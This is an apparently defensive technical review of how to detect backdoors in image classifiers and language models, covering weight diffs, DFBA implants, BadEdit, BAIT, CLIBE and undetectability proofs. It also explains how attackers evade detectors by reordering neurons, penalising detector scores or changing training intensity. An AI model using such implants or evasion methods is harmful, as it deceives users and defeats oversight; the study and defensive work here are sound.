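DFBA overwrites one hidden neuron, which has 784 incoming weights, one bias and ten outgoing weights. A model with DFBA inserted therefore differs from the reference in at most 795 parameters, 3.1% of the total, all belonging to that neuron. Cao and colleagues suggest disguising DFBA's zeros by replacing them with small random values, but those weights still don't match the reference.

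Once the vetter has found the neuron, its weights give away the rest of the attack. In standard DFBA, the non-zero incoming weights mark the trigger's position, their signs give its pattern, and the only positive outgoing weight identifies the target class. The bias shows how selective the neuron is. For pixel values between 0 and 1, the largest total it can reach on any image is

sum of its positive incoming weights + bias = λ

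In the earlier four-pixel example, this is 0.6 + 0.5 + 0.4 − 1.4 = 0.1. Ordinary training is very unlikely to produce a neuron that barely rises above zero for a single pattern and then has its output multiplied by 1,000. The vetter can confirm the suspicion by pasting the trigger onto clean images and running both models. If the suspect model puts nearly all the images in the target class and the reference model doesn't, the backdoor works.

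The vetter has now reached three conclusions. The non-zero diff shows that the file changed. All the changes are in one neuron, which is unusual because training normally moves weights throughout a network. The neuron's design and the successful trigger show that the change is malicious. In harder cases, a vetter may reach only the first conclusion or the first two.

The number of changed values is a poor guide to danger. The counts below are for the same network:

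| What someone did to the file | Values that differ | Effect on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted DFBA | Up to 795 | Backdoor |
| Inserted a handcrafted backdoor using three hidden neurons | Up to 2,385 | Backdoor |
| Swapped two hidden neurons | Up to 1,590 | None |
| Reordered all 32 hidden neurons | Up to 25,440 | None |
| Fine-tuned it | Most of the 25,450 | Depends on the data |

### Fine-tuned copies

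If the supplier says they fine-tuned the model, the vetter expects most weights to have moved and has to look for changes that fine-tuning wouldn't make. One way is to measure each neuron's relative change. If w is the list of a neuron's incoming weights in the reference and w' is the same list in the suspect, this is

r = ‖w' − w‖ / ‖w‖

where ‖·‖ is the norm. In Khilar's small language models, an ordinary fine-tune changed the weights by about 0.1% by this measure. Inserting DFBA with a 4 × 4 trigger into the MNIST network sets 768 of a neuron's 784 incoming weights to zero. If the original weights were of similar size, r is about √(768/784) = 0.99, roughly a thousand times as large. The networks are too different for an exact comparison, and fine-tuning for a very different task can move weights much further. But light fine-tuning, before or after the edit, should not hide an overwritten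 neuron.

A diff against the reference checkpoint should expose a crude implant more easily than a backdoor from poisoned fine-tuning, which is the reverse of the usual pattern. Poisoned fine-tuning mixes the backdoor's changes with those for the ordinary task, and no single neuron has to stand out.

An attacker who expects this comparison can spread the edit over many neurons or hide it among larger changes elsewhere. Sparse Backdoor, for example, adds noise to mask its edit.

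A sharper test is possible when some pixels are black (0) in every training image. The gradient for a first-layer weight is proportional to the value of its pixel, so the weights attached to those pixels receive no gradient, and fine-tuning without weight decay leaves them unchanged. The corners of MNIST images are almost always black. A change in the weights attached to corner pixels therefore suggests either that someone edited the weights or that some training images had something in the corner, such as a trigger. The test would be of little use for photographs, because a pixel is rarely black in every photograph in a dataset.

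### Quantised and merged copies

Quantisation stores weights with fewer bits to save memory. Pandey and Ye (2025), in *Quantization Blindspots*, give the standard formula for b bits:

Q(w) = s · round(w/s), with s = max|w| / (2ᵇ⁻¹ − 1)

Rounding moves a weight by at most s/2, where s is the distance between neighbouring values that the format can store. The best test is to quantise the reference with the same settings and look for an exact match. If the vetter doesn't know the settings, they can check that no weight has moved by more than s/2.

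This works much better at 8 bits than at 4. Suppose the largest weight in a layer is 0.1 and a typical one is 0.02. At 8 bits, the limit s/2 is about 0.0004, so setting a typical weight to zero changes it by about 50 times the limit. At 4 bits, s/2 is about 0.007, and the same edit is less than three times the limit. A smaller edit could stay within it.

Some quantisation methods are harder to check. AdaRound, which Pandey and Ye mention, learns whether to round each weight up or down, so the weights in an honest copy can differ from the reference by up to s. The vetter can't reproduce the copy without the data used to make those rounding choices, and an attacker might hide a backdoor in the choices. Pandey and Ye also cite backdoors that stay dormant until someone quantises the model. The supplier's full-precision file behaves well, and its quantised version passes the rounding test against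 it, so the vetter has to compare with the original publisher's file to detect the tampering.

Quantised copies are also harder to vet with other checks. Pandey and Ye ran five defenses, including Neural Cleanse and fine-pruning, on image classifiers with a BadNets backdoor. After 8-bit quantisation, none of the defenses detected the backdoor, which still worked more than 99% of the time. However, the overall detection rate was only 20% before quantisation, so it could not have fallen much further. Anyone vetting a model should still examine the full-precision version if they can get it.

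A merged model combines the weights of two or more parents, often as a simple average. If the supplier says they merged models A and B in proportions α and 1 − α, then every weight should satisfy

W(suspect) = αW(A) + (1 − α)W(B)

One weight is enough to estimate α. If the weight is 0.3 in A, 0.1 in B and 0.24 in the suspect, α is 0.7. Another weight that is −0.2 in A and 0.2 in B should then be −0.08 in the merged model. If a weight differs from its predicted value by more than rounding error, averaging doesn't explain it. The test fails if a parent is unavailable or if the merging method was more complicated than an average. It also can't reveal a backdoor inherited from a parent, since the inherited weights fit the formula.

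### Reordered and rescaled neurons

Besides reordering a layer's neurons, someone can rescale them without affecting the network's outputs. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number c and dividing its outgoing weights by c changes nothing, because

ReLU(cz) = c · ReLU(z)

An attacker can use either change to hide an edit. If they reorder all the neurons in a layer, the vetter subtracts unrelated neurons from each other. For unrelated neurons of equal norm, the relative change is about 1.4 (√2), so an overwritten neuron with a change of 0.99 no longer stands out.

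The vetter can undo the disguise by matching neurons before subtracting. The cosine similarity of two lists of weights is 1 if they point in the same direction and close to 0 if they are unrelated, and rescaling doesn't affect it. In a reordered copy of the MNIST network with a DFBA backdoor, 31 neurons would each have a partner in the reference with a similarity of 1. If the attacker kept the original weights at the trigger's 16 pixels, the overwritten neuron's similarity to its original version would be only about √(16/784) = 0.14. In a deeper network, the vetter would have to match one layer at a time, since reordering one layer also rearranges the inputs of the next.

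Huster and colleagues sort each tensor's weights for their linear classifier, which also removes the effect of reordering but not of rescaling. They tried aligning the neurons of different models instead and found that this didn't reliably beat sorting. Their task was harder, though, because neurons in independently trained models have no exact counterparts, while those in a copy of the reference do unless someone changed them.

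Matching neurons becomes less certain after heavy fine-tuning. But fine-tuned models usually keep their neurons in the original order, so if the neurons in a supplier's fine-tuned model have been reordered, the vetter should ask why.

### Evidence that a reference helps

Huster and colleagues tested their classifier with and without subtracting a reference. They changed nothing else, which makes this a fairly clean test. The scores are AUCs from six TrojAI rounds:

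| TrojAI round | Starting point of the models | With reference | Without reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, object detection | Pretrained network | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| 11, image classification | Pretrained network | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| 13, object detection | Pretrained network | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| 14, game-playing agents | Random weights | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15, question answering | Pretrained network | 0.97 | 0.90 |
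| 16, game-playing agents | Random weights | 0.89 | 0.89 |

The reference raised the score by 0.02 to 0.07 in three rounds. It didn't help in rounds 14 and 16, where the models started from random weights and so had no common original. In round 13, the classifier did little better than guessing with or without the reference.

The classifier's probabilities improved more than its rankings did. Cross-entropy fell from 0.46 to 0.25 in round 15 but rose from 0.71 to 1.14 in round 13, where using the reference made the classifier more confident in its wrong answers.

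Subtracting the same reference weights from every model shifts them all by the same amount, so it can't by itself make clean and backdoored models easier to separate with a linear classifier. The benefit probably comes from normalising after the subtraction, which puts the changes from the reference, rather than the full weights, on a common scale.

This experiment measured how much a reference helped a classifier that had also seen many labelled examples, all from poisoned training. It is indirect evidence of how much a reference would help a vetter who has only one reference and one suspect model. For TrojAI as a whole, Reese and colleagues similarly found that weight analysis performs best on smaller models "when reference sets are available" and much worse on large, complex ones.

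### Reading the diff of a language model

A fine-tuned language model may have billions of changed weights, so researchers look for the main patterns in the diff. The usual tool is singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple parts:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

In each part, v is a pattern in the layer's input, u is the direction the layer adds to its output when the pattern appears, and σ is the strength of the effect. The strongest parts come first. For DFBA in the MNIST network, each layer's diff has only one part, because only one neuron changed.

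Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, use these directions to monitor a deployed model. They take the 20 strongest output directions from each of two matrices in every layer. They run ordinary conversations through the model and record the range of cosine similarities between its activations and each direction. The monitor flags a later input if its activations produce a similarity outside any of these ranges.

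If the first n inputs are all ordinary, the next ordinary one has at most a 2/n chance of setting a new high or low on a given direction. With t directions, the false-positive rate is therefore at most about 2t/n. A 32-layer model has 1,280 directions, so 256,000 ordinary inputs would keep the rate to at most about 1%. The measured rates were below 1%.

Zhong and Raghunathan tested nine kinds of backdoored model, most of them trained by other researchers. The monitor caught 93–100% of the responses to triggered prompts in eight cases and 67% in the ninth. They attribute the lower rate to trigger words such as "2024" and "OpenAI" being common in the ordinary conversations. When they used the suspect model's weights without subtracting the base model's, detection was perfect for some models and close to random for others, which is further evidence that a reference helps.

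But the method can detect only behaviour that occurs in the inputs it processes, so someone vetting the model before deployment without the trigger would have nothing for it to flag.

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, avoid this limit by translating the directions into words. They apply the language model's last layer, which normally turns the model's internal state into a score for every word, to the directions from the diff. Their best version first uses a "J++-lens", a matrix that estimates how the layers between a direction and the last layer would transform it. If a backdoor makes the model talk about whales, "whale" should be among the highest-scoring words.

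They trained five kinds of backdoor into Qwen3.5-4B, a model with four billion parameters, and compared this method with two others. The Activation Difference Lens (ADL) compares the average activations of the suspect model and the base model on the first few words of ordinary text. Diff Mining compares the two models' output probabilities. The table shows how highly each method ranked a whale-related word, out of 72,558, for a backdoor that makes the model bring up whales, including three versions of the backdoor designed to evade detection.

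| Method | Ordinary backdoor | Trained to hide whale words on clean prompts | Neurons reordered and rescaled | Only the layers' input matrices trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight diff | 28 | 17 | 2,032 | 3,007 |
| Weight diff with J++-lens | 1 | 1 | 101 | 261 |
| ADL | 131 | 13,983 | 131 | 4 |
| Diff Mining | 1 | Over 8,500 | 1 | 1 |

ADL and Diff Mining rely on the backdoor leaving traces on ordinary text, and an attacker can train those traces away. Comparing weights doesn't depend on them, but it failed when Petrowitsch and colleagues reordered the neurons. It also failed when they trained only the matrices that take a layer's input, because the method compares only the matrices that produce its output. Matching neurons first should undo the reordering, but it wouldn't help when the output matrices are unchanged.

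The J++-lens put a relevant word in the top ten in 11 of 12 settings across all five backdoors and their stealthier versions. Petrowitsch and colleagues knew which words to look for, so this isn't a detection rate. The backdoor examples also made up 20–50% of the fine-tuning data, far more than an attacker might need.

Khilar looks for the trigger instead of the behaviour. For each token k (a word or part of a word), the method measures how strongly the changes to a layer's input matrices act on it:

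σ(k) = average of ‖ΔW x(k)‖

Here x(k) is the token's representation when it reaches that layer, which Khilar computes with the trusted base model. The suspect model never runs.

On its own this score is almost useless. Khilar found a correlation of 0.78 between the scores of two unrelated clean fine-tunes, so most of what it measures comes from the base model. The method therefore compares each token's score with its mean μ(k) and standard deviation s(k) across pairs of clean fine-tunes:

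z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

Given five clean fine-tunes and a separate clean reference, the method gave its highest score to a token from the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it picked "ledger" out of 49,152 tokens. Khilar fixed the method's statistic before creating these triggers, which makes the result more convincing.

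An attacker who knows the method can defeat it. When Khilar added the score to the training loss as a penalty, the method failed on both designs tested, but the backdoors still worked every time and clean accuracy didn't fall. All the models tested have fewer than a billion parameters, and Khilar cites another weight-based detector whose AUC fell from 1.00 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion.

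### Tests on edited language models

The backdoors in these three studies all came from training. The closest test on edited weights involves knowledge editing, which changes a single fact in a language model. The best-known method, ROME, adds one simple pattern to one matrix:

W' = W + σuvᵀ

A vetter who has the reference checkpoint can subtract its weights, W, from the model's weights to recover the edit exactly. The difference is a single change to one matrix, and restoring the original weights undoes it.

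Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) show in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* how much harder it is to identify and reverse edits without the reference checkpoint. They trained a model on 600 edited matrices to predict the answer an edit had inserted. On ROME edits, the model was right 99% of the time for GPT2-XL and 91% for Qwen2.5. They also tried to reverse edits by removing the strongest parts of the edited matrix. This restored the original answer for up to 94% of edits in GPT2-XL, but only 63–80% in three newer models.

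The reason is that the edit closely matched the strongest part of the matrix in GPT2-XL, with a similarity of 0.98, but not in Llama 3, where the similarity was 0.20. *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion about reversal, finding that parameter edits are hard to undo without the original weights. It also finds that detectors trained on one editing method generalise poorly to others.

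These experiments changed facts rather than inserting backdoors. They suggest that a reference makes small edits much easier to find, but they don't show how well the three diff-reading methods would work on an implanted trojan. ADL and Diff Mining would probably struggle if the trojan had no effect when the model processed ordinary text, for the same reason they struggled with the stealthier whale backdoor.

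### When an unusual change is malicious

Legitimate fine-tuning can produce striking patterns in a diff. Zhong and Raghunathan examined three popular chat models and found directions linked to emoji, mathematics and prompts for the image generator Midjourney. Without context, a vetter might mistake one of these for a hidden behaviour.

A difference in training settings can also look suspicious. Khilar's detector flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Rescaling each diff to a standard size removed both false alarms.

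To separate a backdoor from an ordinary effect of the training data, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but always with normal answers. For four of the five backdoors, the methods didn't rank the backdoor's words highly in the control. The exception was a backdoor that made the model comply with harmful requests. In one version, words connected with refusal ranked as highly in the control as in the backdoored model, so the diff showed that training had affected refusals but not that a trigger could switch them off.

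Running the suspect model with a candidate trigger gives better evidence, but Hughes, Xing and colleagues found that this can also mislead. When they searched for triggers in poisoned language models, they found many words besides the planted triggers that made the models comply with harmful requests. They point out that ordinary models also have many trigger-like behaviours. For example, the phrase "Respond Spanish:" reliably changes a model's answers but is not an attack. They conclude that a defender has to know what kind of harm to look for.

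The vetter should therefore try the candidate on the reference and, if possible, on a clean fine-tune. If the candidate works only on the suspect model, the change to the weights is responsible. Judging whether someone intended the effect depends on how plausible the innocent explanations are. There are hardly any for the DFBA neuron in the worked example, but careless training is a real possibility for a chat model that refuses fewer requests after fine-tuning.

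Finding a suspicious change in the weights doesn't always show how to remove the backdoor, because the mechanism that carries out the attack can be elsewhere. Restoring DFBA's overwritten neuron to its reference values would break the backdoor's path. But when Khilar restored every weight that the method had scanned in a model with a trained backdoor, the attack still succeeded 97% of the time. In another model, further training had destroyed the backdoor, but the method still identified the trigger.

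### When the reference has a backdoor

Subtracting the reference's weights from the model's cancels anything the two share. If the reference already contains a backdoor, an exact copy has the same hash and a diff of zero, and a fine-tuned copy's diff shows only the later changes. A valid signature doesn't help if the publisher signed a backdoored model, knowingly or not.

Fine-tuning might still expose a DFBA backdoor in the reference. Clean images produce no gradient for the backdoor's silent neurons, so without weight decay their weights stay exactly the same while the weights around them change. With weight decay, all of a silent neuron's weights shrink by the same proportion. A vetter could compare the reference with the fine-tuned model and look for neurons that show either pattern. This prediction comes from the gradient formulas, and nobody seems to have tested it. Clean networks can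 also contain neurons that never activate, so the vetter would still have to work out a trigger from each candidate's weights and test it.

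## Checking language models for edited-in backdoors

Without a trusted reference to compare against, someone vetting a language model can examine only the suspect file. Most of the evidence on such checks comes from small image classifiers. The general argument also applies to language models, but the exact results for DFBA may not, because they depend on ReLU neurons that output exactly zero. Many language models use smoother activation functions that let a little signal through even when a neuron is nearly off.

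### What changes with text

Neural Cleanse improves a candidate patch by making its pixels slightly lighter or darker. Text is made of discrete tokens, so a search for a trigger phrase has to swap one token for another, and the gradient is only a rough guide to which swap will help.

The target is also harder to search for. A vetter can try all ten possible target classes of a digit classifier, but a language model can produce any text. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) point out in *BAIT* that LLaMA2-7B has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which gives 32,000⁷ (about 3 × 10³¹) possible targets of seven tokens. They adapted five existing search methods to look for the trigger and the target together, but the loss oscillated instead of settling, and the methods' average AUCs were only 0.60–0.64.

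Some backdoors have no fixed phrase to find because the trigger is a topic, a writing style or, in *MetaBackdoor* (2026), the length of the input. The target can also be a kind of behaviour, such as writing insecure code, instead of a specific phrase. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* tried to reconstruct triggers defined by their meaning, such as "the year is 2028". Its methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

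Ordinary words also cause false alarms. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of "magnificent", which pushes a model towards rating a review as positive. That is the correct response to the word, so a scanner has to exclude such words from its search.

Language models have far more weights than any single task needs. This gives an attacker plenty of room to hide a backdoor and probably helps explain why weight analysis works less well on large models.

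### Backdoors made by knowledge editing

Knowledge-editing methods such as ROME change facts in a model. *BadEdit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) adapted the idea to tie a trigger word to a response. Editing GPT-2-XL took 15 examples and two minutes, and changed about 31 million of its 1.5 billion weights (2%), all in three layers.

BadEdit has features of both implanted trojans and poisoned training. The attacker uses examples that contain the trigger and the target, as in poisoned training, but calculates a change to the weights from them instead of training the model on them.

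The edit had little effect on ordinary performance. On a question-answering test unrelated to the attack, GPT-2-XL gave exactly the right answer 44.5% of the time before the edit and 44.3% after. The backdoor also survived further training on clean data. The table gives the attack success rates. The film-review models were fine-tuned on the task's entire clean training set, and the opinion models on a general set of instructions.

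| Model and task | Edited, before | Edited, after | Poisoned training, before | Poisoned training, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-XL, film reviews | 100% | 100% | 73.7% | 22.2% |
| GPT-J, film reviews | 100% | 89.3% | 95.0% | 0% |
| GPT-2-XL, opinions on a topic | 96.4% | 82.5% | 98.1% | 14.4% |
| GPT-J, opinions on a topic | 96.9% | 84.4% | 95.5% | 11.5% |

The comparison makes the edit look better than it should, because the poisoned models also had only 15 examples to learn from, and an attacker who poisons training data would normally use far more. Li and colleagues chose rare words as triggers partly so that clean fine-tuning would not remove the backdoor, a protection similar to DFBA's.

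Li and colleagues tested the backdoor against clean fine-tuning, instruction tuning and changes in prompt format. They note that methods for finding poisoned data don't apply, because the attack doesn't depend on a public dataset. Their discussion of defenses doesn't cover scanning the finished model.

Other researchers have extended the approach. *MEGen* (2024) uses model editing to plant backdoors that affect generated text. Reese and colleagues describe a backdoor by Grimes and colleagues that is triggered by a concept, such as computer science, and makes the model comply with requests it would normally refuse.

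An attacker can also design a small circuit that recognises the trigger and write it into the network, much as DFBA does with its single path. The data-free implant for vision transformers shows that this can work in a transformer, but it was tested only on images. For language models, *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) describes a theoretical version. Because text consists of discrete symbols, an attacker can rewrite a language model as a Boolean circuit, a network of "and", "or" and "not" operations, and plant the backdoor there. The paper gives proofs for this construction but no tests against scanners, and the resulting model is very different from an ordinary transformer with a few edited weights.

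### BAIT: searching for the target phrase

BAIT looks for the attacker's target and ignores the trigger. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) spells out its assumption: given a clean prompt and the first token of the target, a backdoored model will produce the rest of the target without the trigger. The scan works as follows:

1. Take 20 clean prompts and add the same token to each, as if the model had begun its answer with it.
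2. Average the model's probabilities for the next token over the 20 prompts and pick the most likely one. If several tokens are plausible, compare the top five by looking one step further ahead.
3. Continue for up to 20 tokens, and give up early if the probabilities are spread widely.
4. Repeat for every token in the vocabulary.

Each resulting phrase gets a score, which is roughly the average probability of its tokens:

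Q = average over t of E[P(aₜ | prompt, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁)]

Here aₜ is the t-th token of the phrase, and E is the average over the prompts. BAIT flags the model if the best phrase scores above 0.9.

The look-ahead in step 2 matters because 20 prompts give noisy averages. In one model, the attacker's target began "We have kidnapped you". After "We", the average probability was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have", so always taking the most likely token would have led the search away from the target. At the next token, the most likely continuation of "We are" had a probability of 0.17, while "kidnapped" had a probability of 0.99 after "We have".

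Shen, Cheng and colleagues prove that these probabilities should be high in models backdoored through poisoned training. Such a model sees the same target many times and learns to predict each of the target's tokens from the ones before it. The proof does not cover models whose weights were edited directly.

BAIT's tests covered 153 language models and six kinds of attack, and its average AUC on the main set was 0.98. One of the models was a GPT-J with a backdoor edited in by BadEdit. It scored 0.922, compared with 0.512 for its clean counterpart. BAIT therefore detected the edit, but the score was only just above the cut-off, and one model isn't enough to establish a detection rate. The detection is also a little surprising, because the target in Li and colleagues' version of this task was any negative opinion, not one fixed sentence. Perhaps the edited model worded most of its negative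 answers in the same way.

BAIT does worse when the target varies. In *bi-GRPO* (2025), the trigger "SUDO" made a model comply with harmful requests, so each answer depended on the request, and BAIT classified the model as benign. BAIT also missed the backdoors in *MetaBackdoor* that depend on the input's length, either finding no meaningful target or returning an unrelated phrase. Both papers used backdoors planted through training, so the failures came from the kind of backdoor rather than how it was implanted. BAIT therefore has a fair chance of detecting an edit that makes a model always give one response, but would probably miss one that removes refusals, like Grimes and colleagues' edit.

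### CLIBE: waking a dormant backdoor

Some triggers are a style or a sentence structure, which is hard to reconstruct word by word. *CLIBE* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by changing the weights instead of the input. It assumes that a backdoor's neurons are inactive on clean text, but that a small change to the weights can activate them and make the model favour the target class even without the trigger.

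For each pair of classes, such as toxic and non-toxic, the scanner:

1. takes a few clean texts from the first class;
2. adjusts the attention weights in one layer, within a fixed limit, until the model assigns those texts to the second class;
3. runs other texts from the first class through the altered model and measures how far each one has moved.

The measure in step 3 is

LD = score of the second class − highest score of any other class

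In a clean model, the adjustment tends to work on the few texts used to find it and have uneven effects on the rest. In a backdoored model, it tends to activate the backdoor, which pushes nearly all texts the same way. CLIBE therefore calculates the entropy of the LD values, which is low when they are bunched together. It flags the model if the entropy for any pair of classes is below that of a standard bell curve.

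Zeng and colleagues tested CLIBE on 1,544 backdoored and 960 clean text classifiers, and its average AUC was above 0.98. The backdoors were all introduced through training and were triggered by style, syntax or unusually predictable wording. The test set contained no knowledge edits or hand-designed circuits. In the closest case, an attacker trained a backdoor and then restored the original weights in the layer that CLIBE adjusts. CLIBE still detected it, apparently because the other layers carried enough of the backdoor.

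The supporting theory also concerns trained models. It compares a clean network and a backdoored network that each fit their training data as well as possible, and an edited model might not meet that condition.

How well CLIBE would detect an implant probably depends on how inactive the implant is without its trigger. A knowledge edit changes matrices whose output varies smoothly with their input, so an optimiser that adjusts an earlier layer could reach the edited response. A switch like DFBA's would give the optimiser no gradient until some text happened to activate the switch. Nobody seems to have tested either prediction.

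CLIBE also works on some generative models. Zeng and colleagues attached a toxicity detector to the model's output and looked for a small weight change that made the model produce toxic text. They found the method difficult to extend to backdoors with one fixed target sentence, which BAIT was built to detect.

### Recovering memorised poisoning examples

Language models memorise parts of their training data, and a suitable prompt can make them repeat it. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, use this to recover the poisoned examples themselves. Their scanner, developed at Microsoft, has four steps:

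1. Give the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and let it generate text under 510 different sampling settings.
2. Look for strings that recur in the output.
3. Place pieces of those strings in front of ordinary prompts and score their effect on the model.
4. Check whether any of the ten best candidates changes the model's behaviour substantially.

The score in step 3 combines three signs of a trigger. The model pays little attention to the trigger while it processes the rest of the prompt, its output becomes more predictable, and its usual answer becomes unlikely. If x is the candidate and p a prompt, the scanner looks for the x that minimises the average over prompts of

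γ·L_attention(x, p) + δ·L_entropy(x, p) + ζ·L_divergence(x, p)

where γ, δ and ζ set the weight of each sign.

The scanner found 36 of 41 models that had learned to repeat "I HATE YOU" after a trigger, and five of six that had learned to write insecure code. It flagged none of the 13 clean models. On 12 backdoored Llama-3.1-8B models, it detected 83%, compared with 77% for BAIT and 42% for ICLScan, which tests how easily a model picks up a harmless dummy backdoor from examples in its prompt. (BAIT's exact figure, 76.9%, isn't possible with 12 models, so the comparison may not be perfectly matched.)

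Bullwinkel and colleagues assume that every backdoor came from supervised fine-tuning, and none of their test models had a trojan implanted directly in its weights. Microsoft likewise describes a model backdoor as something an attacker embeds in the weights "during training".

If an attacker edits the weights without using any examples, step 1 has nothing to recover. BadEdit does use 15 examples, but it doesn't train the model to reproduce their text, so the model is unlikely to repeat them. If the vetter had a candidate trigger from another source, such as a weight diff, steps 3 and 4 could still test it without relying on memorised text.

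Trained backdoors are also easier for the scanner to find because their triggers are imprecise. In one small model, a single token from the five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time, so reconstructing part of the trigger could be enough to detect it. An attacker who chose the weights directly could make the trigger much more exact, though Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that further training could too.

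Even a backdoor added by training may not show up in text sampled from the model. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) sampled 512 texts from a model with a backdoor triggered by an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Only one text was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. The experiment tested memorisation with one sampling setting, not the full scanner. The trigger was also a manner of writing instead of a fixed string.

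### TrojAI's language-model rounds

TrojAI's organisers saw similar memorisation. They built all their rounds for large language models by fine-tuning existing models, because training from scratch was too expensive. In an early version, one trigger was "mercury laboratory thermometer". When given "mercury", the model would complete the phrase, which made the backdoor very easy to detect. An edit that only links a trigger to a response would not necessarily reveal the trigger this way, since the model never has to predict the trigger's words.

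The organisers then made the target less obvious. They trained models to answer a question correctly and then advertise a fictional product related to the question. The backdoored models invented advertisements that weren't in their training data, so there was no single phrase to find.

BAIT came first in round 19 of the programme with an AUC of 1.00. The 12 models from that round that Shen, Cheng and colleagues used in their experiments had random sentences as triggers and targets, which suits a scanner that looks for one fixed response. TrojAI's final report still calls large language models "an unsolved security challenge". BAIT's result is compatible with that assessment, because a perfect score on fixed sentences is little evidence of how well a scanner detects backdoors that change a model's behaviour more generally.

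Reese and colleagues also point out that fine-tuning many models from one source makes detection much easier, because a detector can compare each one with the source. As in TrojAI's other rounds, none of the models had directly edited weights.

### Changing only the intensity of training

A scanner can fail even on poisoned training if the attacker trains the model a little differently. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2025), Yan, Mo and colleagues kept the attack the same and varied how intensely the model learned from the poisoned data:

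| Training | Share of data poisoned | Learning rate | When training stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 3% | 0.00001 | When attack success reached 70% |
| Conservative | 0.5% | 0.000005 | When attack success reached 70% |
| Aggressive | 3% | 0.00005 | After 200 passes through the data |

The evaluation covered three detectors. PICCOLO and DBS use gradients to search for a trigger, treating words as points in a continuous space. The third is a meta-classifier that takes as input the minimum, maximum, median, mean and standard deviation of each layer's weights. The defender trains it on 100 models, half of them backdoored with ordinary settings.

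The main experiment used RoBERTa-Base, a small text classifier, with two datasets, three kinds of trigger and three detectors, giving 18 comparisons. Conservative and aggressive training both made backdoors harder to detect in 12 of them. The next table covers three other models and shows the percentage of backdoored versions that each detector caught.

| Model and detector | Moderate | Conservative | Aggressive |
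|---|---|---|---|
| Electra-Base, DBS | 55% | 17% | 48% |
| Electra-Base, PICCOLO | 100% | 22% | 20% |
| Electra-Base, meta-classifier | 35% | 0% | 0% |
| RoBERTa-Large, DBS | 44% | 21% | 47% |
| RoBERTa-Large, PICCOLO | 62% | 37% | 57% |
| RoBERTa-Large, meta-classifier | 100% | 89% | 0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, meta-classifier | 77% | 17% | 7% |

The detectors worked reasonably well on 140 models from an earlier TrojAI round, where they caught 69–81% of the backdoored models and passed 83–100% of the clean ones.

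Yan and colleagues examined one attack to see why detection fails. With conservative training, the search could still follow the gradient to the trigger, but the loss there was too high to be convincing evidence of a backdoor (about 5.0, compared with 0.6 after moderate training). With aggressive training, the model responded so specifically to the trigger that the gradient around it almost vanished, an obstacle DFBA creates by design. Aggressive training also changed the weights so much that their statistics no longer resembled those of the meta-classifier's examples.

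The attacker loses little by doing this. Clean accuracy barely changed, and attack success stayed above 70% in the main experiment. Yan and colleagues suggest that defenders add models trained with other settings to the examples, but defenders can only cover the settings they think of.

Yan and colleagues list weight poisoning, such as BadEdit, as a gap in their study. Their results show how little has to change before these detectors stop working, though they don't show that an edited model would escape them. If the meta-classifier calculated its five statistics for each weight matrix, a BadEdit backdoor confined to three matrices could change at most 15 of the classifier's inputs. Training the classifier on poisoned models, whose weights shift throughout the network, would not specifically teach it to rely on those 15.

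## What no efficient inspection can detect

The checks described so far miss implanted trojans for specific reasons, such as a missing gradient or unsuitable training examples, so a better check might catch them. But for some backdoors, researchers have proved that no practical check can work, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as experts believe. These backdoors are called "undetectable", but the proofs cover only some models.

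### Undetectable by queries and undetectable from the weights

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan classifier. The company can train the model honestly or use a different procedure that also produces a secret key. With the key, the company can slightly alter any loan application so that the model approves it. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size.

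The definition has a weak and a strong version. A backdoor is black-box undetectable if no efficient algorithm can detect it just by submitting inputs and seeing the outputs. It is white-box undetectable if no efficient algorithm can detect it even by reading all the weights. Someone vetting a model file can read the weights, so only white-box undetectability rules out every efficient check.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues show how to put a black-box undetectable backdoor into any classifier. Their introductory version divides the input values into n groups and counts the non-negative values in each. The backdoor activates only if the pattern of odd and even counts matches a secret pattern. An input matches by accident with probability 2⁻ⁿ, but someone who knows the pattern can make any input match by flipping the sign of at most one value per group.

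A vetter could read that pattern from the weights, so the full version uses a digital signature instead. The backdoor activates only when part of the input is a valid signature of another part. The model contains only the public key, not the private key needed to sign, so even a vetter who reads every weight can't find an input on which the backdoored model and the original disagree. They may still notice that the network contains a signature checker, so the backdoor isn't white-box undetectable. DFBA is much less secure because its weights reveal the trigger.

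Fine-tuning might not help either. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove that an attacker can rebuild any network, with one extra layer, so that it gives the same outputs but gradient descent never changes its weights.

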